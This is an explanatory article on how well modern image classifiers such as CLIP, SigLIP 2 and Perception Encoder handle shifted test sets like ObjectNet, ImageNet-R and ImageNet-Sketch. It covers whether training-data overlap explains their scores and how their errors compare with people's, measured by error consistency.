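Some of the recent progress comes from tuning to these test sets. Bolya and colleagues tracked accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on six other test sets, including these four, while choosing their training recipe. They kept heavy random cropping and changes in brightness partly because these help in unlikely scenes "like in ObjectNet", where accuracy rose by 2.4 points. A final stage of training at higher resolution, without extra computation, added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 points on the average of the six. The videos added about one point on ObjectNet and 1.4 on ImageNet-A. All of these may be real improvements in recognition, but people who build models now know the four sets in advance, which the designers of ResNet did not.

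### Scores from linear probes

Zero-shot scores are now higher than linear-probe scores on the hardest sets. ViT-22B, a Google image network with about 22 billion parameters, has been scored both ways. *DINOv3*, a paper on a Meta model, lists ViT-22B's linear-probe scores, and Bolya and colleagues list the zero-shot scores of LiT-22B, which adds a text encoder to the same network.

| The same image network | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
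|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (ViT-22B) | 89.5% | 74.3% | 83.8% | 94.3% |
| Zero-shot (LiT-22B) | 85.9% | 87.6% | 90.1% | 96.0% |

The probe is 3.6 points better than the zero-shot model on ImageNet and 13.3 points worse on ObjectNet. Differences in the test procedure may explain part of this. For example, the zero-shot model may have had fewer class names to choose from. But the pattern agrees with OpenAI's finding for CLIP that training on ImageNet's photographs teaches a classifier things that are useful mainly on those photographs.

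*DINOv3* (2025) trained its model without labels or the captions that CLIP uses. With a linear probe, the model scored 10 points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2, on ImageNet-R, 6 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 points higher on ObjectNet. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, it scored slightly below Perception Encoder's probe and above SigLIP 2's. High scores on these sets therefore don't require captions, although DINOv3's probe still needs ImageNet's labels to attach names to what the encoder has learned.

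### How close is that to people?

On ImageNet-A, the first zero-shot model in Bolya and colleagues' comparison to reach the estimated human score of 90% was introduced by *CoCa* in May 2022, about three years after the test set appeared. Fine-tuned networks, which the comparison excludes, may have reached it slightly earlier. The three-year figure is uncertain because CoCa leads the human estimate by only 0.2 points, and a score near 90% on 7,500 pictures has a standard error of about 0.35 points. The human estimate is much less certain than CoCa's score. If people actually score 85%, an older Google model called BASIC (85.6%) had already matched them, but if they score 93%, no model in the comparison has.

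As scores rise, wrong labels can account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Perception Encoder misclassifies about 555 of ImageNet-A's pictures. Li and colleagues' volunteers removed 127 pictures as faulty, so those pictures could account for up to 23% of the model's errors.

ObjectNet's human accuracy of 95% comes from seven annotators. Its standard error could be as much as 5 points, which would put Perception Encoder's 88.2% within sampling error, though a real gap is likely. The gap also depends on which classes are included. On all 313 ObjectNet classes, Perception Encoder scores 79.0% and SigLIP 2 scores 78.1%. If the annotators' scenes came from all of ObjectNet, the fairer gap is 16 points, which is too large for the small sample to explain. However, the annotators had an easier task than the models.

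Kul's measured figures, which CoCa matched at 200 milliseconds, are more reliable but cover only a few chosen classes. They give little indication of when a model will match people on the whole set with no time limit, and no published human figure is reliable enough to estimate that date.

ImageNet-R has no human figure, but at least 456 of its 30,000 labels are estimated to be wrong. Someone who identified every picture correctly would therefore score at most about 98.5%. SigLIP 2 scores 96.6%, so if the estimate is right, people can beat it by at most about 2 points. CoCa was practically as close in 2022, two years after ImageNet-R appeared. SigLIP 2 misses roughly 1,020 pictures, and if it named the object correctly in every mislabelled one, wrong labels would account for 45% of those misses.

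The same reasoning is much less useful on ImageNet-Sketch, where the upper limit of about 94.4% is 17 points above CoCa's 77.6%. Untrained people would have trouble with the dog breeds and might well score below CoCa.

### Chatbots as classifiers

GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude can name what a picture shows, though nobody built them as ImageNet classifiers. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025), Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues gave such models the list of possible classes and several pictures at a time, and asked for the class of each picture. Their test sets included ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but not ObjectNet or ImageNet-A. For comparison, the paper lists OpenCLIP H, an open model of the CLIP type, and Model Soups, which averages several fine-tuned networks into one.

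| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Soups ViT-G (fine-tuned) | 90.9% | 95.5% | 74.2% |
| OpenCLIP H (zero-shot) | 84.4% | 93.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 84.4% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 82.1% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | 71.4% | 57.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 70.4% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5% | 66.3% | 51.2% |
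| Llama 3.2 | 49.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% |

GPT-4o and the ResNet-101 in the earlier table both have an ImageNet accuracy of 77.2%. On sketches of the same 1,000 classes, the ResNet's accuracy falls by 50 points and GPT-4o's by 10, so GPT-4o's accuracy depends much less on whether the image is a photograph.

All seven chatbots score below both specialised models on every set in the table. Some of their errors probably come from the procedure, since choosing from 1,000 names for several pictures at once requires them to keep track of the names and pictures as well as recognise objects. The reasoning model o4-mini did better when it received fewer pictures at a time. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored a point higher on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, whereas almost every other classifier scores lower, so small differences between these scores shouldn't carry much weight. In a smaller test, the reasoning models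 o1 and o3 slightly outperformed GPT-4o on most tasks that involve naming things, and Ramachandran and colleagues found no clear trend when they varied o4-mini's reasoning effort.

Most of these models came out in 2024. None of the studies discussed here reports a score on any of the four sets for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5, all from September 2026. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested the three on 24 other visual tasks, including counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes, each of which had a version with a distribution shift. Under the shift, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, from 87.6% to 73.0% for Gemini 4 Argon and from 71.3% to 48.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. The newest models evidently still lose accuracy when visual puzzles change, but these are tests of spatial reasoning, and a model that fails at jigsaws could still recognise the objects in ObjectNet.

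### What the best models still get wrong

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of Perception Encoder's or SigLIP 2's mistakes on the four sets. The closest work on ObjectNet is Mayo and colleagues' experiment on viewing times, which included a strong version of CLIP. Their published accuracies, weighted by the size of each group of pictures, imply that about half of CLIP's errors fell on the one-fifth of pictures that people needed longest to recognise. CLIP still missed 3% to 6% of the pictures that most people recognised within 50 milliseconds.

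Testing on all 313 ObjectNet classes instead of 113 also lowers accuracy, by 9 points for Perception Encoder and 14 for its smallest version. A longer list offers more wrong answers to choose from, and the added classes may also be harder to recognize. The published scores don't separate the two causes.

OpenAI said in 2021 that CLIP had trouble with fine distinctions, such as those between car models, aircraft variants and flower species. This weakness would hurt most on ImageNet-Sketch, which includes many dog breeds. Later models have largely overcome it on photographs. Perception Encoder's zero-shot accuracy is 94.7% on a standard test of car models, 91.4% on flowers and 96.9% on breeds of cats and dogs, though only 78.2% on aircraft. Bolya and colleagues give only one overall score for ImageNet-Sketch, so it is unknown whether the model can also tell breeds apart in drawings. Some of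 its errors on ImageNet-Sketch must be due to wrong labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* estimates that 2,861 of the sketches are mislabelled. If Perception Encoder named the object correctly in all of them, they would account for about 24% of its errors.

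## Do later models generalise, or had they already seen such images?

A network trained only on ImageNet has seen almost no drawings, so its score on ImageNet-Sketch shows how well it can apply what it learned from photographs to drawings. A model trained on pictures from the web has seen millions of drawings, and its score may show only that it can recognise new examples of a familiar kind of picture.

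*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated the size of this difference. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training pictures, so the study used LAION-200M, a public collection of about 200 million captioned web pictures. At least 7.9% of these (about 16 million) are renditions, or 13.9% (about 28 million) by a less strict count. The same two counts for ImageNet's training set give 0.4% (roughly 5,000) and 1.2% (roughly 15,000).

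### Is it the pictures or the method?

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in several ways besides its training images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from text instead of class labels | Training on the same ImageNet photographs with text and with labels | None |
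| Wording of the class descriptions at test time | Over 100 combinations of wording, some with random words added | No more than from mixing in random guesses |
| Contrastive training | Several such methods trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Number of training pictures | Earlier studies that trained on random parts of a dataset | None |
| Kind of training pictures | Training on a broader collection from Flickr | Large |

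To compare training on text with training on labels, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one network on these photographs with the text and another with the class labels. The best network trained on the text reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and an advantage would be hard to see at such low scores. But they also trained a CLIP-type model on all of ImageNet, using a sentence made from each class name as the text. It scored 76.6% on ImageNet and was no more robust than an ordinary classifier.

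They then did the reverse, keeping the broader pictures and removing most of the language. A CLIP model trained on 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets. They trained another network on the same pictures without text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%, almost as high as CLIP, and had similar effective robustness.

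This is good evidence that CLIP's robustness comes from its training pictures, but it doesn't show what about them matters. A large part of ImageNet also comes from Flickr, so the website can't be the whole explanation. ImageNet's annotators kept only photographs that showed the right object, while the broader collection had no such check. That collection may have taught the network more general features, or it may simply have contained more pictures like those in the tests. ImageNet-R's images come mainly from Flickr too, so some could even be in the collection.

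### Copies and similar pictures

Suppose a test image is a sketch of a dog. The training data may contain the same sketch, a different sketch of a similar dog, or only sketches of other things, such as cats and teapots. In the first case the model may have memorised the answer, but in the last it still has to work out what a dog looks like as a sketch.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), an earlier study from the same group as the estimate of renditions, measured how copies and similar pictures in the training data affect CLIP's performance. It counted two pictures as near copies if a CLIP model assigned them almost identical vectors. LAION-400M, the collection from which LAION-200M comes, had near copies of 1,553 images from ImageNet-Sketch, 297 from ImageNet-R, 5 from ImageNet-A and none from ObjectNet.

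Copies explain very little of the accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. The 1,553 duplicated sketches make up 3.1% of the test set. A CLIP model trained on LAION got up to 69% of them right and 35% of the sketches least like anything in its training data. If removing the copies from the training data lowered accuracy on the duplicated sketches from 69% to 35%, the score on the whole test set would fall by about 1 point.

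Similar pictures are far more common. To remove them, the researchers used ImageNet as a yardstick. They added its training photographs to LAION-200M, and for each test image $t$ they found the most similar ImageNet photograph. They then deleted every web picture $x$ that was more similar to the test image than that photograph was:

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z),$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two pictures' vectors. After this, the training data contained nothing closer to any test image than ImageNet did. They repeated the procedure for each test set and trained a new CLIP model each time.

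| Test set | Web pictures removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

A standard network with the same ImageNet accuracy as this CLIP would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Removing pictures similar to the test images from CLIP's training data reduced its lead over that score from 36 points to about 31, so these pictures explain only about 15% of the lead. The researchers concluded that CLIP's performance does not come mainly from them.

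### The same style

The 2023 study removed sketches that closely resembled a test image but left many others. A sketch of a teapot could stay if every test image had a closer match among ImageNet's photographs. The study acknowledged this and gave reasons for not removing every sketch. It was unclear, for example, whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph should count as a sketch.

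In their 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted a picture as natural if it kept fine surface texture, as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, and as ambiguous if it was a mixture or hard to place. One annotator labelled 19,000 web pictures this way, and the team used most of those labels to train classifiers to sort the rest of LAION-200M. They kept only pictures the classifiers sorted with high confidence, which left 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions.

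They then trained small CLIP models on sets of pictures that were equal in size but different in content. The photographic test sets in the table below include ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The rendition sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets of paintings, drawings and graphics from another collection, DomainNet.

| Training data (57 million pictures) | Average on five photographic sets | Average on seven rendition sets |
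|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million natural pictures and 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random pictures from LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost almost half its accuracy on renditions but very little on photographs. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch was much closer to that of networks trained on ImageNet. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions restored accuracy on renditions without lowering it on photographs, so anyone who simply wants a model that recognises drawings has good reason to include them.

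The two removals led to different conclusions because the 2023 study removed only pictures similar to those in the test sets. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their new classifiers to the remaining data, at least 11 million clear renditions were still there, out of about 16 million. The models in the 2023 study had lost the sketches most like the test images, but they could still learn what drawn objects look like from millions of others.

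The two results are compatible. CLIP seems to need renditions in its training data to do well on ImageNet-Sketch, but they don't have to resemble the test sketches closely. It may be combining what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketches from drawings of other things. That would be generalisation, though a more limited form than recognising sketches after training only on photographs. The 2023 study left open whether CLIP can combine the two in this way, and neither study tested it directly, for example by removing every drawing of a dog and keeping all the others.

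The 22% is also well above chance, so CLIP does learn something about renditions from photographs. In another experiment, models trained on more photographs needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. But the 22% may be slightly too high, because the rendition test sets contain some ordinary photographs. On cleaned versions of the sets, the model trained on natural pictures scored 17.8%, compared with 39.6% for the one trained on random pictures.

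These models were small, and their largest training set had 57 million pictures. Perception Encoder, one of the current leaders, learned from 5.4 billion, about 95 times as many. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold at larger scales because the relative loss on renditions stayed about the same as they increased the training data from 4 million to 57 million. That is reasonable evidence, but a long extrapolation. SigLIP 2 recognises renditions very well, scoring 96.6% on ImageNet-R, but that score doesn't show how well it would do if it hadn't trained on any.

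### Odd poses and small objects

Renditions in the training data don't explain CLIP's gains on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The model trained only on natural pictures had about the same effective robustness on photographic test sets as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Removing pictures similar to ObjectNet or ImageNet-A also lowered scores by only about 0.3 points.

But none of these studies removed all pictures of objects in odd poses or of small objects in cluttered scenes, and the web probably has many more of both than ImageNet does. Removing similar pictures may have missed them, because it relied on CLIP's own measure of similarity, which may give more weight to what an object is than to which way up it is. So the objection about ImageNet-Sketch could also apply to ObjectNet. It would be harder to test there, since a classifier would have to pick out unusual poses among millions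 of pictures.

Barbu and colleagues took precautions with ObjectNet, but mostly against other problems. Its images have a red border that testers must remove before running a model. If a training picture still has the border, they note, a reverse image search can confirm its source. Researchers had already found accidental overlap between ImageNet and a popular set of bird photographs, which cast doubt on some published results.

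The ban on training guards against fitting a model to the particular look of ObjectNet's photographs. Barbu and colleagues also deliberately provided no training set, because training and test images collected together can share patterns that people don't notice but a large model can exploit. These measures don't stop a model from learning about upside-down chairs from other websites, and weren't meant to. The ban also doesn't stop developers from choosing a training recipe by its ObjectNet score, since that doesn't involve training on the images.

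### Distortions that are rare on the web

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing models on changes that are unlikely to appear in any training data. *LAION-C* (2025) applies six artificial distortions, at five strengths, to ImageNet validation photographs. The task is to choose among 16 broad categories, so random guessing gets 6.25% right.

Nineteen students took the test in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click a category. They gave 11,400 answers in total. In the table below, EVA-G is the large transformer with the highest overall score, and the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

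| Distortion | What the software does | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and offsets its colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
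| Luminance checkerboard | Makes neighbouring squares lighter or darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with patches of other pictures | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| All six | – | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 19.9% |

The 55.2% is the average of the six best scores, not one person's score. Each student seems to have seen only two of the distortions. EVA-G still scores 12 points higher, and two chatbots, GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%), score higher than the average person.

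The evidence suggests that these models had little experience with LAION-C's six distortions. The researchers easily found web pictures with the kinds of noise and blur used in ImageNet-C, and LAION-C was further from LAION than ImageNet-C was (a Fréchet Inception Distance of about 70, compared with 40). The strongest evidence may be that fine-tuning a large CLIP-based model on photographs with the six distortions raised its average accuracy from 57% to 88%. A model that already had plenty of experience with them would have improved less.

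EVA-G's lead over people comes almost entirely from three of the six distortions. It averaged 57.7% on the mosaic, vertical lines and glitched pictures, where people averaged 55.1%, but 77.2% on the other three, where people averaged 38.8%. Shapes and stickers hide between 62% and 93% of the object, and the researchers suspect that models recognise some of these pictures from the background that remains visible. People could use the background too, but a model that answers "boat" because it detects water hasn't necessarily recognised a boat. The researchers also suggest that some models do well on covered objects because their training included filling in hidden parts of pictures. If so, covered objects are more familiar to those models than the rarity of the distortions on the web suggests.

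LAION-C makes it hard to argue that later models succeed only on kinds of image they have already seen. But it doesn't test natural shifts, because its underlying photographs show objects much as ImageNet usually does, with no drawings and few odd poses. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial changes poorly predicted robustness on ImageNetV2, so a high score on LAION-C doesn't establish that a model could recognise an upside-down chair without having seen one.

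### People have seen such pictures too

The adults who take these tests have seen picture books, cartoons and toys since childhood, as well as chairs stacked upside down on tables. If experience with drawings makes CLIP's score on ImageNet-R less impressive, it also seems unfair to compare people with a network that has seen almost no drawings.

This is a good reply if the question is whether a model recognises drawings as accurately as people do, because it then doesn't matter how either of them learned. It is less convincing if the question is whether people can do something that networks trained on photographs can't, because some evidence suggests that people need little practice with pictures. *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability* (Hochberg and Brooks, 1962) describes a child who had little exposure to pictures until he was 19 months old. He learned words from real objects and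 toys, and nobody taught him what pictures meant. When the researchers then showed him line drawings and photographs of familiar objects, he could name them.

Like the CLIP model trained only on natural pictures, the child was tested on drawings after learning from other things. He did well, while the model was only slightly more than half as accurate as one whose training data included renditions. But the study tested only one child, and his exposure to pictures was limited, not zero. He had to name only a few things he knew well, whereas the model chose among hundreds of classes. He had also handled solid objects and watched them move, which may teach more about shape than still photographs do. The study makes it likely that people can recognise simple drawings without being taught to, but it doesn't show that adults would do as well on ImageNet-R's cartoons and tattoos without years of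 practice.

The reply is stronger for odd poses, because a child who plays with a cup sees it from every side. Human accuracy on ObjectNet therefore reflects plenty of relevant experience that ImageNet's photographs don't provide. But some of what people learn must carry over from one object to another. With unlimited time, Ollikka and colleagues' participants recognised almost 99% of the rotated objects, and they are unlikely to have seen all 51 kinds of object at such angles before. Researchers could test a model for the same ability by removing rotated objects of some classes from its training data, keeping those of other classes, and checking whether it recognises the rotated objects that were removed.

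## Do models as accurate as people make the same mistakes?

A classifier that matches people's accuracy may still get different pictures wrong than people do. Suppose a person and a model each name 95 of 100 pictures correctly. They might miss the same five, or the person might miss five blurry ones while the model misses five that people find easy. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so researchers have to compare the answers picture by picture to tell them apart.

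### Counting shared errors

The obvious measure is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. But two observers who are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90% of the pictures even if they never miss the same one. *Beyond accuracy* therefore corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If the two accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the errors are independent, chance agreement is

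$$c = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Error consistency compares this with the observed agreement $o$:

$$\kappa = \frac{o - c}{1 - c}.$$

A value of 1 means that the observers succeed and fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means that they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they agree less often than chance predicts.

For the person and the model, $c = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. If they agree on 92 of the 100 pictures, $\kappa = (0.92 - 0.905)/0.095 \approx 0.16$. They each miss five pictures but have only one miss in common. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows how to interpret $\kappa$ when two observers are equally accurate. A value of 0.16 is what we would expect from a model that copies the person's result on 16% of the pictures and answers independently on the rest.

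Error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right. If a person calls a helmet a bowl and a model calls it a ball, they count as agreeing, because both are wrong.

### People and networks

On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, *Beyond accuracy* reports an average error consistency of 0.331 between people. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system, reached 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. Adding feedback evidently isn't enough to make a network's errors human-like.

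Geirhos and colleagues made the same comparison for their 52 models and 17 test sets. Most models, whatever their design or training method, tended to miss the same sketches as each other, while people missed different ones. The clearest exceptions were CLIP and networks trained on 940 million images. Some of these were the first models found to make mistakes more like those of people than those of standard networks.

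| Observer compared with people | Accuracy, average of 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | below 73.3% | about 0.43 (inferred) |
| CLIP | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 with the strongest adversarial training | 50.1% | 0.240 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| Noisy Student | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | 43.4% | 0.165 |

Geirhos and colleagues plotted the value for people against people but didn't give the number. The 0.43 is an estimate based on *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, in which Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) write that a value of 0.37 halved the remaining gap to people. The previous record was 0.31, so people should be at about 0.43.

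On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, conflict pictures and blurred photographs, where people were more accurate than the models, more accurate models made more human-like errors, and accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. On the other twelve sets, where the best models beat people, more accurate models were no more human-like. Noisy Student had the highest accuracy of all 52 models but a lower error consistency than an ordinary ResNet-50. Adversarial training in its strongest form lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 54.5% to 50.1% but raised its error consistency with people from 0.178 to 0.240.

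### Why networks err alike

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts. If so, two different designs trained on the same pictures should make more similar mistakes than one design trained on two different sets. They tested this by comparing a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a VGG-16 also trained on ImageNet, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on the repainted version of ImageNet.

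| Test pictures | ResNet-50 and VGG-16 | ResNet-50 and ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Edge drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Conflict pictures | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The prediction held, though only barely on silhouettes. This supports the idea that training images matter more than model design, but it doesn't identify any particular shortcut.

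It is less clear why CLIP errs more like people. The amount of training data can't be the whole reason, because Noisy Student learned from a comparable number of images. Better labels don't seem to be the reason either. Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but its errors were hardly more human-like. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder also did poorly on most of the sets, so CLIP's training method isn't enough without a suitable design.

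### How far to trust the numbers

Two observers can only reach a high error consistency if they are about equally accurate. If a person gets 75% of a set right and a network gets 20% right, they agree on at most 45% of the set, even when the person also gets right every picture that the network does. Chance agreement is 35%, so $\kappa$ can't exceed about 0.15. ResNet-50 is in roughly this position on the conflict pictures, where it mostly follows texture and only the shape counts as correct, so its $\kappa$ of 0.068 partly reflects low accuracy.

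This limit could also explain part of the split between the five sets and the other twelve. Improving a model raises the highest possible value while the model is less accurate than people, because the two accuracies get closer, and lowers it once the model is more accurate. Klein and colleagues warn that a model may appear less human-like simply because it is more accurate. They also point out that people's accuracies are closer to each other's than to the models', which makes high values between people more likely.

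Unequal accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole gap. CLIP's accuracy typically differed from people's by about 15 points on a given kind of picture, judging by the average squared difference that Geirhos and colleagues report. If people score 70% and a model scores 85%, their error consistency can be at most about 0.58, which is twice CLIP's actual value.

Measured error consistency also depends on which pictures happen to be chosen. Klein and colleagues estimate that with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for one pair of observers is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models. Averaging over many observers and test sets narrows it. When they resampled the 2021 data 10,000 times, people were still more consistent with each other than with the models. But each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so small differences between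 models could be due to chance. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have ranked second in error consistency.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer and an accuracy near 75%, and never above 90%. If one observer makes no mistakes, error consistency is zero regardless of the other's answers. The measure is therefore of little use for comparing the best models with people who have unlimited time, when both are close to perfect. The evidence comes mostly from brief displays of altered pictures, which cause enough errors to compare.

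### Blurring the picture

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported that ViT-22B had set a record for error consistency with people. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) then reported a higher score for Imagen, an image generator that researchers had turned into a classifier. Imagen also classified images by shape rather than texture 99% of the time. One hypothesis was that learning to generate images makes a model see more as people do.

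Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They blurred the test pictures for OpenCLIP H, a model that doesn't generate pictures, and its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37 without any retraining. Imagen's was 0.31. Shrinking the pictures to Imagen's size and enlarging them again gave OpenCLIP H 0.35. The human eye and the early stages of vision also filter out fine detail, especially when a picture is shown only briefly.

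Blurring may have produced some of this gain by bringing OpenCLIP H's accuracy closer to people's. The model was 78% accurate on the unblurred pictures, above the human average, and Wolff and colleagues note that a classifier needs roughly human accuracy to reach the highest error consistency. Still, the result suggests that people and CLIP-type models differ partly in how much detail they receive, and not only in how they recognise objects.

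### Newer comparisons

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares people and models on distorted pictures. Whether one person missed a picture was a better guide to another person's response than to almost any model's.

Vision-language models seem closer to people than ImageNet classifiers are. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports this for the conflict pictures, on which ImageNet classifiers do especially badly.

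*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) measured how often a model labeled a silhouette with the most common answer of ten people, right or wrong. More accurate models did not agree with people more often on this measure. Geirhos and colleagues, using a different measure, found that they did on five image sets, including silhouettes. Both results can be true, since a model may misidentify the same silhouettes as people but give different wrong answers.

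Kul's 2026 article also reports that when people and models misidentified the same ObjectNet picture, they often gave different names. This was most common in the free-naming experiment, so the answer format probably accounts for some of the difference.

Kul reports much higher agreement than the other studies. With nine options, agreement between people and the best models was 0.77 to 0.82, and CoCa agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. But these values aren't comparable with error consistency, because Kul appears to have calculated them from the names chosen instead of from whether each answer was right. Two observers who both correctly answer "mug" are then counted as agreeing on one of nine names.

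High accuracy alone can produce such values. People were right on 86% of these pictures and CoCa on 92%. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong names, a person and CoCa would choose the same name about 79% of the time. Correcting for a chance agreement of one in nine gives a value of 0.77. The same calculation for two people gives 0.71. CoCa could therefore agree with people more than people agree with each other, even if it shared their errors only by chance. Kul also warns that higher accuracy can raise agreement without making the errors more similar.

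Kul also compared which classes were harder for each observer. The most common human pattern, found in 65% of participants, was to do about equally well on all nine classes, and CoCa was the only model to show it. This is weak evidence that CoCa and people share a strategy, because any observer who is good at every class will show this pattern.

### What different errors mean for users

A model's mistakes are easier to foresee when people make the same ones. Someone checking a model's labels will look hardest at the pictures they find unclear, and if the model fails on those too, they will catch many of its mistakes. But if a model mislabels a plate because the plate is standing on edge, the mistake can surprise a user who recognized the plate easily and saw no reason to check the label.

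When two observers label the same pictures independently, it helps if they make different errors, because a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, *Beyond accuracy* notes that ensembles work best when their members' errors are independent. The next table applies error-consistency values from this section to two observers who are each 95% accurate.

| Pair of observers | Error consistency | Both wrong | One right, one wrong |
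|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| Person and CLIP | 0.28 | 1.6% | 6.8% |
| Two people | 0.43 | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| ResNet-50 and VGG-16 (value from sketches) | 0.74 | 3.8% | 2.5% |

If somebody could settle every disagreement correctly, a person and CLIP together would mislabel at most 1.6% of the pictures, compared with 2.3% for two people and 5% for one person alone. These percentages are only illustrative, since the three measured values come from harder pictures and less accurate observers. But they show why an equally accurate model can be a better second checker than another person, and why a second network of the same kind adds little. To get this benefit, the person has to label each picture before seeing the model's answer, which takes much longer than looking over a list of labels.
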